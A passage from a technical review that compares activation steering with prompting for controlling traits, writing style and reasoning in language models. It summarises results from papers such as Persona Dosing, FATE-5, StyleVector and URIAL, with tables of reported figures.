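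Contrastive decoding had the steeper slope on 30 of the 35 attributes. It did especially well on "tense", where the slope rose from 0.10 to 0.99, and on "anger", where it rose from 0.17 to 0.81. The five exceptions were "agreeable", "friendly", "generous", "warmth" and "active". Chat models tend to be agreeable and friendly without being told, so adding those words to a prompt probably changes their predictions very little. Scaling up such a small difference may mostly amplify noise.

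The comparison favored the sliders. It tested values of λ from −10 to 10, so the three lowest levels pushed against the attribute. The effect leveled off above about 3.3, and the finished product's sliders run only from 0 to 3, so users have a narrower range than the slopes suggest. In a study, 12 people matched an average of 3.61 of 4 target features with the new interface and 3.31 with ordinary chat. But the interface also had menus and switches, so the sliders may explain only part of the difference.

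Contrastive decoding can provide smooth intensity control without editing activations, but it requires the model's full token probabilities and more computation. With three sliders, Zhang and colleagues' software has to run the model five times for each token.

### Persona Dosing: requesting a score instead of a coefficient

A coefficient of 2 can be weak for one trait and far too strong for another. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this by measuring the effect of each strength and using the measurements to convert a requested score into a strength. They steer with FLAS, a trained network that beat prompting on AXBENCH and has the same lead author. Its strength setting, T, serves as the steering coefficient. They trained FLAS on answers that showed seven traits, including sycophancy and humor, without giving it the intended strength of each answer.

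The researchers first measure a dose-response curve. The model answers ten questions, ten times each, at 13 values of T from 0 to 3. GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and they average the scores at each value of T.

These averages are noisy, so a higher T sometimes gets a lower score. Isotonic regression corrects this by finding the closest curve that never falls. Suppose T = 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give average scores of 5, 30, 26 and 70. The 30 and the 26 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. The fitted scores are 5, 28, 28 and 70.

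Finally, they invert the curve. For a requested score r, they choose the smallest strength whose fitted score reaches it:

T*(r) = min {T : ŝ(T) ≥ r}

Here ŝ is the fitted curve, which joins the measured points with straight lines. In the example, a request for 49 is halfway between 28 and 70, so T is halfway between 1 and 1.5, at 1.25. A request for 90 is unreachable because the curve stops at 70, and so is a request for 3, because the unsteered model already scores 5.

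They then fixed each strength and tested it on ten new questions. For sycophancy on Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Requested score | T | Score on new questions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 1.11 | 37.1 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 1.49 | 56.3 | 3.8 |
| 80 | 2.20 | 80.5 | 0.5 |

The average error is 3.55 points, and coherence stayed above 88 out of 100 throughout. The calibration is necessary because evenly spaced strengths would not have given evenly spaced sycophancy. In the table, raising sycophancy from 40 to 60 took an increase of 0.37 in T, while raising it from 60 to 80 took 0.71.

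Sycophancy was one of the better-controlled traits. On the same model, a request for a hallucination score of 80 produced 61.3, and a request for an evil score of 40 produced 23.9. The researchers made 28 requests of each model, four levels for each of seven traits, and many of the requested levels could not be reached.

| | Reachable requests | Reachable, with coherence of at least 75 | Average error |
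|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 19 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 20 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 13 | 4.7 |

The errors cover only the reachable requests, so Gemma's low figure describes half of the requests. Some requests were unreachable because they were for less of a trait than the model shows by default. Each model could reach only one of the four levels of optimism, for instance. The researchers did not use negative strengths, which might have reached some of these lower levels.

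The method controls the average score, and individual answers can be far from it. In one published example, a Llama model with a further-trained version of the network responded to an opinion about smartphones. Requests for sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced answers that scored 14.6, 83.4, 85.9 and 84.3. Since the model's average for requests of 40 was 38.1, other answers to those requests must have scored much lower. Requesting moderate sycophancy may therefore produce a mixture of flattering and plain answers, which might suit a researcher studying averages but not a user who wants mild flattery every time. The researchers picked their examples for readability, so it is unclear how common this is.

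Jin and colleagues showed that a calibrated steering strength can be fairly accurate. But they compared their method only with other kinds of steering, so their study doesn't show whether it is more accurate than a prompt.

The accuracy seems to come more from the calibration than from the network. When the researchers calibrated a plain difference of means for three traits on Qwen, it reached 9 of 12 requests with an average error of 8.2, compared with 11 of 12 and 6.2 for the network. Three other language models scored both methods on 17 requests that both could reach on Llama. None of their scores showed a clear difference in error, but all three models rated the network's answers 12 to 16 points higher for coherence.

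### FATE-5: a soft prompt that takes numbers

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) compared steering with prompting and with a soft prompt that changes continuously. Each target profile was a list of five scores from 0 to 100, one for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

FATE-5 uses a small network to turn these five numbers into 64 soft-prompt vectors. The researchers trained the network on about 46,000 dialogue examples and on personality questionnaires, which the model had to answer to fit the profile. This training made the traits stronger but the dialogue less natural, so they added a second stage. The model wrote five replies for each of 200 profiles, and a larger Llama model scored them for naturalness and fit to the profile. The researchers then trained a LoRA, a small addition to the model's weights,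 to prefer the best reply to the worst.

The prompting baseline, Big5-Scaler, states the five scores in the system prompt. The steering baseline adds a vector for each trait in the middle half of the layers, with a coefficient proportional to how far the target score is from 50. PsychAdapter and DPG are trained networks that take the five scores as input. PsychAdapter outputs vectors for those layers, and DPG outputs changes to the weights.

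In the main test, two copies of a model with different random profiles talked for ten turns about a topic chosen to bring out one trait. Judges said which speaker showed more of the trait and rated the dialogue's naturalness. In the table, the first number is the percentage of correct choices (guessing would give 50), and the second is naturalness out of 100.

| | People, Llama-3-8B | LLM judges, Llama-3-8B | LLM judges, Gemma-2-9B | LLM judges, OLMo-2-13B |
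|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 73.3 / 74.4 | 63.7 / 39.4 | 65.3 / 54.1 | 51.3 / 39.8 |
| Steering | 78.5 / 20.2 | 77.3 / 2.6 | 74.3 / 7.9 | 80.3 / 21.6 |
| PsychAdapter | 71.2 / 53.6 | 77.0 / 14.7 | 78.7 / 28.2 | 69.7 / 21.0 |
| DPG | 69.9 / 66.2 | 66.7 / 33.8 | 63.0 / 34.8 | 69.7 / 26.9 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7 / 67.8 | 75.3 / 43.0 | 76.3 / 39.1 | 72.7 / 45.4 |

Human raters put steering 5 points ahead of prompting, but this is weak evidence because they judged only ten dialogues per method. The language-model judges rated 100 dialogues per method for each model tested and put steering ahead by 9 to 29 points, which is stronger evidence. But steering made the dialogues far less natural on every model. FATE-5 came close to steering's accuracy on Llama and Gemma while avoiding most of that loss of naturalness.

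A lower steering coefficient might have done better. The researchers chose the coefficient by how well the model predicted held-out dialogue, excluding only values that produced degenerate text. They didn't look for the best balance of accuracy and naturalness, and a score of 2.6 out of 100 suggests that the coefficient was too high.

Choosing between two speakers only tests whether a method gets the order right. To test whether a request for 70 produces a 70, the researchers had the models answer two personality questionnaires that weren't part of FATE-5's training. They varied one trait's target from 0 to 100 and calculated its correlation with the questionnaire score. Then they set 25 random profiles and calculated the root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight. The table shows the correlation followed by the error.

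| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.93 / 20.7 | 0.86 / 18.0 | 0.65 / 25.4 |
| Steering | 0.45 / 28.8 | 0.74 / 28.6 | 0.78 / 26.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 0.67 / 28.8 | 0.36 / 39.8 | 0.66 / 27.3 |
| DPG | 0.74 / 28.5 | 0.48 / 30.8 | 0.69 / 28.7 |
| FATE-5 | 0.99 / 10.5 | 0.99 / 8.9 | 0.98 / 12.4 |

Always answering 50, whatever the request, would give an error of about 28.9. Steering did barely better than that, while prompting did clearly better on Llama and Gemma.

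This test favors FATE-5, the only method with any training on questionnaires. It probably also understates how well steering works. With one of Banayeeanzade and colleagues' vectors, 72.7% of open-ended answers expressed the target emotion, but only 1.7% of multiple-choice answers did. Given that gap, FATE-5's accuracy on questionnaires may not carry over to conversation.

### Continuous input or edited activations?

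FATE-5 matches steering's accuracy on two models without adding anything to the activations during the run, so strong control of personality doesn't require editing activations. Cho and colleagues' tests of partial versions on Llama don't support the continuous input as the explanation for this accuracy.

| Version | Correct choices | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Full FATE-5 | 75.3% | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt without preference tuning | 71.3% | 37.5 |
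| Full method without questionnaire training | 51.3% | 34.2 |
| Numeric prompt | 69.0% | 46.2 |
| Numeric prompt with preference tuning | 60.0% | 48.8 |

Without the questionnaires, judges could hardly tell the two speakers apart, even though the soft prompt's input was just as continuous. The method depended on the questionnaires because they gave the network a scale for learning the difference between a 40 and a 60.

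The numeric prompt in this table is better than Big5-Scaler. It pairs each score with a label and a short description, such as "very low" conscientiousness for someone spontaneous and flexible. It was only 2.3 points less accurate than the soft prompt alone, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 dialogues. It was also more natural than any version of FATE-5 and closed almost half of the accuracy gap between Big5-Scaler and the full method. So part of FATE-5's apparent advantage over prompting came from comparing it with a weak prompt.

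Researchers also fitted each of the more accurate controls to measured behavior. Zhou and colleagues did this by selecting phrases, Jin and colleagues by inverting a curve, and Cho and colleagues by training. Fitting probably matters more than whether the control is a phrase, a coefficient or a soft prompt.

Numeric prompts might also benefit from calibration. On Llama, Big5-Scaler's correlation of 0.93 and error of 20.7 suggest that higher requests generally produce higher scores, but that the scores miss the requested values. A calibration curve could correct some of that error. For example, a developer who wants 80 might write "65/100" in the prompt. Calibration wouldn't correct errors that come from setting five traits at once, and the correlation doesn't measure those errors. No one has yet compared calibrated numbers with a calibrated coefficient on the same requests. The closest evidence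 is Zhou and colleagues' test of calibrated phrases, which the phrases mostly won.

A coefficient would still have an advantage where a prompt's effect jumps from one wording to the next. If "slightly flattering" scores 10 and every stronger wording scores at least 70, no wording will score 40, but some coefficient might. This could happen with prompts like Banayeeanzade and colleagues' for extraversion, which pushed nearly every answer to the maximum.

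## Does steering help when there are examples but no good description?

A developer can ask for sycophancy, anger or formality by name in a prompt, but other targets are easier to show than to describe. An editor may recognize a colleague's prose at once and still be unable to write instructions for imitating it. A difference of means needs only examples, but a prompt can contain examples too. Steering might therefore outperform prompting in these cases, but only if computing a vector from the examples works better than putting them in the prompt.

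### Making a vector from examples alone

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, introduced a method called StyleVector that needs no description of a user's style. It starts from texts the user has already written, such as headlines for a set of articles. For each article xᵢ with the user's headline yᵢ, a language model writes a neutral headline ŷᵢ. The vector is the average difference

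v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

where h is the activation at the last token after the model has read the article and the headline. Both headlines are about the same article, so the topic should mostly cancel and leave whatever the user does differently. One average may be too crude for a user who writes in several styles, and *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) instead makes a separate vector for each cluster of a user's texts.

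Most steering vectors are built with a description available. The persona-vector pipeline begins with a written description of the trait, and AXBENCH's training answers came from a model that knew which concept to include. Bas and Novak found that about 10 examples were enough to determine a vector's direction, but they used written prompts to elicit those examples. In all these cases, the developer could have put the description in the prompt instead, so the vectors' success isn't evidence that steering helps when no description exists.

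These vectors may also work because of the description. Ye and colleagues made vectors from 16 source texts for each of 20 targets, such as coffee, an angry tone and heavy use of emoji. The table shows how often the steered answers expressed the target and stayed readable, averaged over their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | 47.6% | 33.3% |
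| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The bottom row is closest to the situation of someone who has examples but no description. These figures use the best layer and strength for each source. When the researchers chose those settings on separate questions, the gap between the best source and averaged answers was still 20 to 29 points.

Ye and colleagues think the best activations come from just before the model produces the behavior, when it is preparing to do so. To test this with examples alone, they wrote source texts with three worked examples and an answer that stopped right before the target. On the 20 behaviors, the resulting vectors were weaker than those from instructions. On 16 word-relation tasks, such as giving antonyms, they worked far better than vectors averaged over finished answers.

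So examples can be enough when the behavior happens at a known point. A writing style has no such point, because it affects every sentence. A developer could still run the model on a request preceded by the author's texts, run it again without them, and subtract the second run's last-token activations from the first's. Ye and colleagues tried a similar subtraction with source texts that contained both an instruction and examples. On Gemma, this raised the success rate of difference-of-means vectors to 86%, from 60% when ordinary negative examples were subtracted. Nobody has reported whether the method works as well without the instruction.

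### Imitating an author from three abstracts

Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, come closest to a comparison with equal numbers of examples. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct an outline of a machine-learning paper and asked for an abstract in its author's style, with three of the author's other abstracts as examples. They made one kind of vector much as StyleVector does, by subtracting activations for the model's own abstracts of the same three papers from activations for the author's abstracts. They made a second kind with a network trained on other authors to predict a vector from three abstracts.

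A classifier then guessed who wrote each abstract. A language model also compared each one with the author's real abstract and picked the better.

| | Right author, 203 known authors | Right author, 328 new authors | Preferred to the real abstract (known authors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 31.0% | 22.9% | 97.9% |
| Few-shot prompt | 28.1% | 18.3% | 91.5% |
| Calculated vector | 34.5% | 26.2% | 94.3% |
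| Predicted vector | 35.0% | 28.4% | 89.6% |
| Few-shot prompt with fine-tuning | 49.8% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Real abstract | 53.2% | 41.5% | – |

The classifier was right 31% of the time even without examples, because authors tend to stick to the same topics. Steering beat few-shot prompting by 6 to 10 points, but roughly half of that gap came from the few-shot prompt doing worse than no examples. The calculated vector beat no examples by only 7 abstracts out of 203 and 11 out of 328.

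The few-shot prompt might have improved with tuning. The researchers tuned the calculated vector's strength and layers but always put three abstracts in the prompt. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author and found that style prompts worked best with five. The calculated vector also used more information than the prompt, because the model needed outlines of the three example papers to write its neutral versions.

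The vectors also may not have captured anything about individual authors. Subtracting a model's text from an author's leaves the author's style plus everything else that distinguishes human writing from the model's. As Popp and colleagues acknowledge, a vector that made all abstracts sound more human could therefore raise the classifier's score without imitating anyone. Contrasting one author with other authors would remove what human writers share but leave in the author's topics. When Popp and colleagues tried this, the classifier was right slightly less often (34% against 36%).

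The preference scores are hard to interpret too. The judge preferred the model's default prose to the real abstract 97.9% of the time, but a perfect imitation of the real abstract should score about 50%. Some of the drop from 97.9% may therefore reflect better imitation. Fine-tuning scored below 50%, and its abstracts were often repetitive.

### Copied wording and unequal examples

A few-shot prompt can also fail because the model imitates the examples too literally. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) asked Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B to rewrite a text in the style of an example, which was either one text or several posts joined together. They compared a single style vector with separate vectors for tone, figurative language, perspective and structure. To make each separate vector, they had the model rewrite the example four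 times with the opposite quality, such as literal wording instead of figurative, and took the difference between the activations for the example and the rewrites. The rewriting instructions name general aspects of style but don't describe the author's own style.

The table gives Qwen3-4B's results for long Reddit posts. Two automatic measures, LUAR and StyleCAV, score similarity to the author's style. The last column measures overlap with the wording of the example.

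| | LUAR | StyleCAV | Meaning kept | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the example | 0.767 | 0.747 | 0.649 | 0.370 |
| Prompt with the model's analysis of the example | 0.649 | 0.612 | 0.926 | 0.104 |
| Single vector | 0.658 | 0.701 | 0.836 | 0.103 |
| Combined aspect vectors | 0.674 | 0.715 | 0.863 | 0.103 |

The prompt with the example scored highest for style because it reused the example's wording instead of preserving the message it was supposed to rewrite. Among the methods that didn't copy, the vectors matched the style better, and the prompt without the example kept more of the meaning. This is fairly good evidence that a vector can carry some stylistic information that a small model's own description leaves out. The results on short Reddit comments are less useful because the prompts produced answers 13 to 26 times as long as the original, which an instruction about length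 might have fixed.

StyleVector's own results are weaker evidence, because the methods used different numbers of examples. On Llama 2 7B Chat, Zhang and colleagues made each vector from a user's whole history, which averaged 18 texts for tweets and 287 for headlines, while the prompts contained only two retrieved texts. Steered outputs had the highest word overlap with the user's actual text on all six tasks. For tweets, the overlap score was 0.283 with the vector, 0.257 with the better retrieval method and 0.251 with no personalization.

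Some of the styles were also easy to describe. For one user who wrote about child safety, the tokens closest to the style vector included a colon, "for" and part of "tips". A good instruction for this style would be "Use a colon followed by a phrase such as 'tips for parents'". Other users often began headlines with a number and ended them with "(PHOTOS)". A language model given the same headlines would probably identify such habits, even if the user had not.

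Examples in a prompt can help more than the author results suggest. For emotions and personality traits, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that few-shot prompts outperformed prompts with descriptions, while their vectors worked very well with 100 examples per class. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) reports that steering helped most models less once the prompt contained examples. This may be because vectors and examples supply much of the same information, although Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 2 27B seemed to benefit from both.

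### Teaching the model a new word

When a concept has no good description, a developer can also add a new word for it and use that word in prompts. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added a new token to Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only its input vector. The training prompts ended with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and the training answers were examples of the concept. The new word is a soft prompt one token long, but users can type it into any sentence once the developer has added it to the vocabulary.

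They trained words for seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and single-sentence answers, with 2,100 examples each. On average, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's default behavior and the training answers. When they instead defined a word in the prompt with 10 examples, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, Gemma closed 46% of the gap, Gemini 2.5 Flash 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86%. The trained words had 210 times as many examples, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. But the results suggest that few-shot prompting looks weak in the author studies partly because those studies used models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

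Researchers can also use the new words to produce the missing description. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma a set of questions about what each word meant, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the replies into an ordinary written instruction. Those instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, but they weren't always accurate. The one for wrong answers told the model to give random words or strings of characters, which scored as more incorrect than the training answers but isn't the same behavior.

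The training answers for these seven concepts came from written prompts such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible", so the concepts have the same circularity as most steering vectors. For a harder target, the researchers chose answers that were more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer, a quality with no obvious description. The learned word produced such answers 66.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% for a prompt with five examples. The word was again trained on far more examples, several hundred.

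Hewitt and colleagues didn't compare their words with steering vectors. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) compared soft prompts with steering vectors trained on the same safety data, using Llama 3 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Soft prompts gave larger safety gains at all seven learning rates tested. However, the training set was large, and with only three texts, gradient descent may overfit a soft prompt more easily than averaging overfits a vector.

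### What else the examples have in common

A difference of means contains every systematic difference between the two sets of examples, even unwanted ones. Suppose a developer collects wistful notes that are all short. In a simplified example with one direction for wistfulness and a perpendicular one for brevity, the notes average (2, 3) and ordinary answers average (0, 0), so the steering vector is (2, 3). A coefficient of 2 adds 4 units of wistfulness and 6 of brevity, so the model may write very short answers that are only a little wistful.

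Collecting more short notes won't help, because averaging removes only what varies between examples. The developer has to change the comparison. If the ordinary answers are just as short as the notes, they average (0, 3), and the vector becomes (2, 0). A few-shot prompt made from the same notes is just as ambiguous, but the developer can add "the length doesn't matter".

In the toy case, the first vector has a cosine similarity of 3/√13, or 0.83, with the brevity direction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* describes a similar real case. The researchers picked examples of ten AXBENCH concepts so that about 90% came from a single topic. The resulting steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and their score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The researchers' own method, which filters out directions along which other concepts' examples also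 vary, still scored 0.543. But it needs labeled examples of those other concepts, which someone with three texts by one author may not have.

Labels can cause the same problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that if nearly all the positive examples end in one answer word and the negatives in another, the vector may mostly encode a preference for one word over the other.

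Length seems to have affected Hewitt and colleagues' hardest target as well, because short answers often had a high probability under Gemini. With the learned word for "short", 72.2% of answers met the probability target, more than with the word trained for that target. Five examples of short answers also did better than five examples of probable ones, at 52.3% against 28.1%. So "short" was a fairly good description of a concept that had seemed to lack one. Length doesn't fully explain the learned words' advantage, though, because they also beat few-shot prompting when the request was for probable answers with many numbers, which were rarely short.

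Small samples add random error to these systematic ones. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that vectors for the same behavior, built from 5 to 30 examples on Llama 2 7B Chat, varied too widely to show which kind of source prompt was best. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), however, vectors from 10 pairs nearly matched those from the full data when each source text contained an instruction or five worked examples. They matched less closely when each text contained only an answer. Writing the instruction requires a description, and adding five worked examples to each text requires more examples than "10 pairs" suggests.

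### A comparison with the same examples

A fair test would give every method the same 3, 10, 30 or 100 texts by each of many authors. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) offers a good task, in which the model receives samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by the same author, and has to write that text. The summary fixes the content, so the comparison can focus on style.

The methods should include a few-shot prompt, a description that a strong model writes from the same texts, a learned word, a longer soft prompt and a steering vector. All of them could use the same neutral versions as negative examples, and each would get the same amount of tuning. Software would reject answers that copied phrases from the examples, and readers who know the author's work would judge the rest without knowing which method produced them. The researchers should also test vectors made from other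 authors' texts. If those work equally well, the original vector probably makes the text sound human in general rather than like the author.

If the written description does as well as the vector, the developer only needed help describing the style. If the learned word matches the vector but no ordinary prompt does, the problem is that existing words don't capture the style, and editing activations isn't necessary. Steering would have a real advantage if its vector beat all the other methods with only 3 or 10 texts, where training a soft prompt is most likely to overfit. Running the test on a small model and a much larger one would show whether that advantage holds for a model that learns better from examples in its prompt.

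## Does steering help with base models that follow instructions poorly?

Prompting works well on chat models in large part because they are trained to follow instructions. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it treats an instruction as the start of a document. After "List some common types of renewable energy", the most likely continuation may be another exam question. Steering doesn't depend on the model following instructions, so it seems that its advantage over prompting should be clearest in base models.

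### Why an instruction fails

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models given a question tend to repeat it, make up more questions, add background, or answer unhelpfully.

The probability of getting an answer depends on what kind of document the text seems to come from:

P(answer) = Σ P(d | text) · P(answer | d)

The sum runs over document types d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bare question has a 60% chance of coming from a list of exam questions and a 40% chance of coming from a help page. An answer comes next 5% of the time on the exam list and 90% of the time on the help page. The probability of an answer is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39. If the prompt opens with three answered questions, the help page might become 98% likely, which would raise the probability of an answer to 0.88.

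A base model can fail to answer a question even when it has the knowledge to do so. A steering vector might fix this by directly making answers more likely, but a better prompt might also fix it by resembling a document in which an answer is more likely to follow.

### Early results on GPT-2-XL and OPT

Turner and colleagues did much of their work on GPT-2-XL, a base model. They made one steering vector by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

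They also compared this vector with a prompt, the word "weddings" placed before each sentence. They used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Each figure is the perplexity divided by the unmodified model's, so anything below 1 is an improvement.

| | Sentences about weddings | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| "weddings" before the sentence | 0.890 | 1.132 |

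Adding the steering vector and prepending the word "weddings" improved the model's predictions of wedding sentences about equally, but prepending the word made its predictions of all other text 13% worse. The experiment tested whether a steering vector just acts like an extra word in the prompt, and the result is decent evidence that it doesn't. It is a weak comparison of steering and prompting, because hardly any real document has a stray "weddings" before a sentence about taxes, and the test measures how well the model predicts existing text rather than the quality of its own writing.

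Turner and colleagues made a second comparison on OPT-6.7B, a base model from Meta, using their "Love" minus "Hate" vector. The main task was to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. They took their prompting figures from *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023), which used different sampling settings and a different sentiment classifier, so each method needs its own baseline. The table shows the result without and then with each method.

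| | Vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews continued negatively | 17.5% → 43.2% | 16.8% → 30.7% |
| Negative reviews continued positively | 44.5% → 56.4% | 14.1% → 36.5% |
| Toxicity of ordinary web text continued by the model | 0.134 → 0.112 | 0.152 → 0.200 |

Against its proper baseline, the prompt gained 22 points and the vector only 12. Turner and colleagues' table makes prompting look as if it backfired because it lists the prompt's 36.5% beside their unsteered 44.5%. The vector did better in the other direction, gaining 26 points to the prompt's 14. It also more than doubled the perplexity of the continuations, a sign of less natural prose, while the prompt raised it by less than 5%. This early evidence on sentiment is close to a draw.

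The toxicity prompt's wording is a likely reason it failed. For sentiment, Pei and colleagues described the document, with prompts such as "The following text exhibits a very positive sentiment". For toxicity, they listed what the text did *not* contain, including threats and profanity. A similar denial about gender stereotypes raised a measure of gender bias from 0.201 to 0.254. OPT could evidently use a description of a document as long as it wasn't phrased as a denial.

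Pei and colleagues' own method avoids the negation without editing activations. It is a form of contrastive decoding that uses the same formula as the style sliders for chat models, but with a negative setting. They put a similar toxic sentence before each text and pushed the model's output probabilities away from its effect. This cut toxicity by 20%, compared with 16% for the vector.

### Steering a base model toward reasoning

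The most impressive recent results concern thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of that training they could replace by steering the base model.

They used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector in the base model by gradient descent. They trained it on places where the two models would have written different tokens, to make the thinking model's choice more likely.

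They then ran the two models side by side. Where both predicted the same next token, the system wrote that token. Where they disagreed, the thinking model's activations determined the category, and the base model wrote the next token while steered with that category's vector. The share of the gap recovered is

(steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

These are some of the results on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. ORZ (Open-Reasoner-Zero) is a family of models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own good answers. The R1-Distill models were trained to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, and QwQ had both kinds of training.

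| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Steered | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

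Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four ORZ pairs. The published figures for the four distilled pairs average about 8% (the study's headline figure of 11% seems to include QwQ). Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitation teaches it new ones. They concede that the low figures could also be because their method of finding vectors works badly on distilled models.

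The choice of vectors clearly matters. On the 1.5B and 32B ORZ pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the benchmarks. Choosing the category at random cut this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the model worse than it was without steering. The method steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens on the ORZ pairs, so the vectors are unlikely to have supplied the answers directly.

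But much of the information came from the thinking model's training. The thinking model's tokens were the training target for the vectors and for the small network that set their strength, and its activations determined when to steer and toward what. It also had to run throughout, so anyone able to use this method could use the thinking model instead. The experiment is good evidence about what base models can do, but it isn't evidence that steering is a practical way to get them to do it. The steered and unsteered base models had the same prompt, so the recovered share doesn't show what a better prompt could have achieved.

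Simpler vectors may not work on base models at all. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested vectors for backtracking, which means abandoning a line of reasoning to try another. A vector from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model apparently represents something related to backtracking but doesn't use it to backtrack.

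### Steering toward an assistant, or toward a task

A direction for assistant-like behavior also seems to exist before any chat training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a chat model's average activations when it answered as itself and when it played characters such as a bard or a hermit. They also ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on answers the chat version had written, and found that the main directions of variation between characters were nearly identical in the two models.

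In pretrained models, however, the direction mostly promotes helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, and inhibits spiritual ones. Steering with it therefore changes the character a base model writes as. The model might write like a consultant and still fail to answer the question, because a consultant's words can appear in a brochure or a memoir as easily as in a reply. The text used to derive the base model's version of the direction again came from a tuned model.

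Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, used labeled examples of each task to learn one constant vector per layer, which they added at every token. This avoided borrowing from a tuned model. Across 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks and 18 models of up to about 27 billion parameters, the vectors raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. The two methods differed by at most 1.1 points on any model, including the three base models, which had no instruction tuning.

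Gröger and colleagues also took trained LoRAs and kept only the part of their effect that was the same for every input. This preserved 85% of the improvement in the three base models and 87% in the instruction-tuned models. Constant edits don't seem to work any better on base models, so any special advantage steering has there must come from prompts working worse.

In their experiments, LoRA kept 83% of its improvement when it was switched on only while the models read the question, but 12% when it was switched on only for the answer. These results fit the idea that a base model first has to identify what kind of text it is reading.

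### Prompts written for a base model

Steering a base model should be compared with a prompt whose natural continuation is the wanted behavior, such as a few questions with good answers followed by a new question, rather than with a bare instruction. Lin and colleagues built such a prompt, called URIAL, from a general description of a helpful assistant and three fixed examples, about 1,000 tokens in all. The example answers had the style of a chatbot, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary.

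They had reason to think this might be enough. When they ran Llama 2 7B over answers written by its chat version, the chat model's next token was the base model's top choice 78% of the time and among its top three 92% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank". These figures somewhat overstate the similarity, because at each step the base model was continuing the chat model's answer.

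OpenAI's models then scored answers to 1,000 requests on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. These are the averages out of 5:

| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, simple template | 2.90 | – | 3.33 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
| Official tuned model | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The prompt closed 91% of the gap between the template and the chat model on Llama 2 7B, and it beat the official tuned versions of the other two base models. Examples without the chatbot style scored only 3.18 on Llama 2 7B, so a study that used them as its few-shot baseline would have greatly underestimated prompting.

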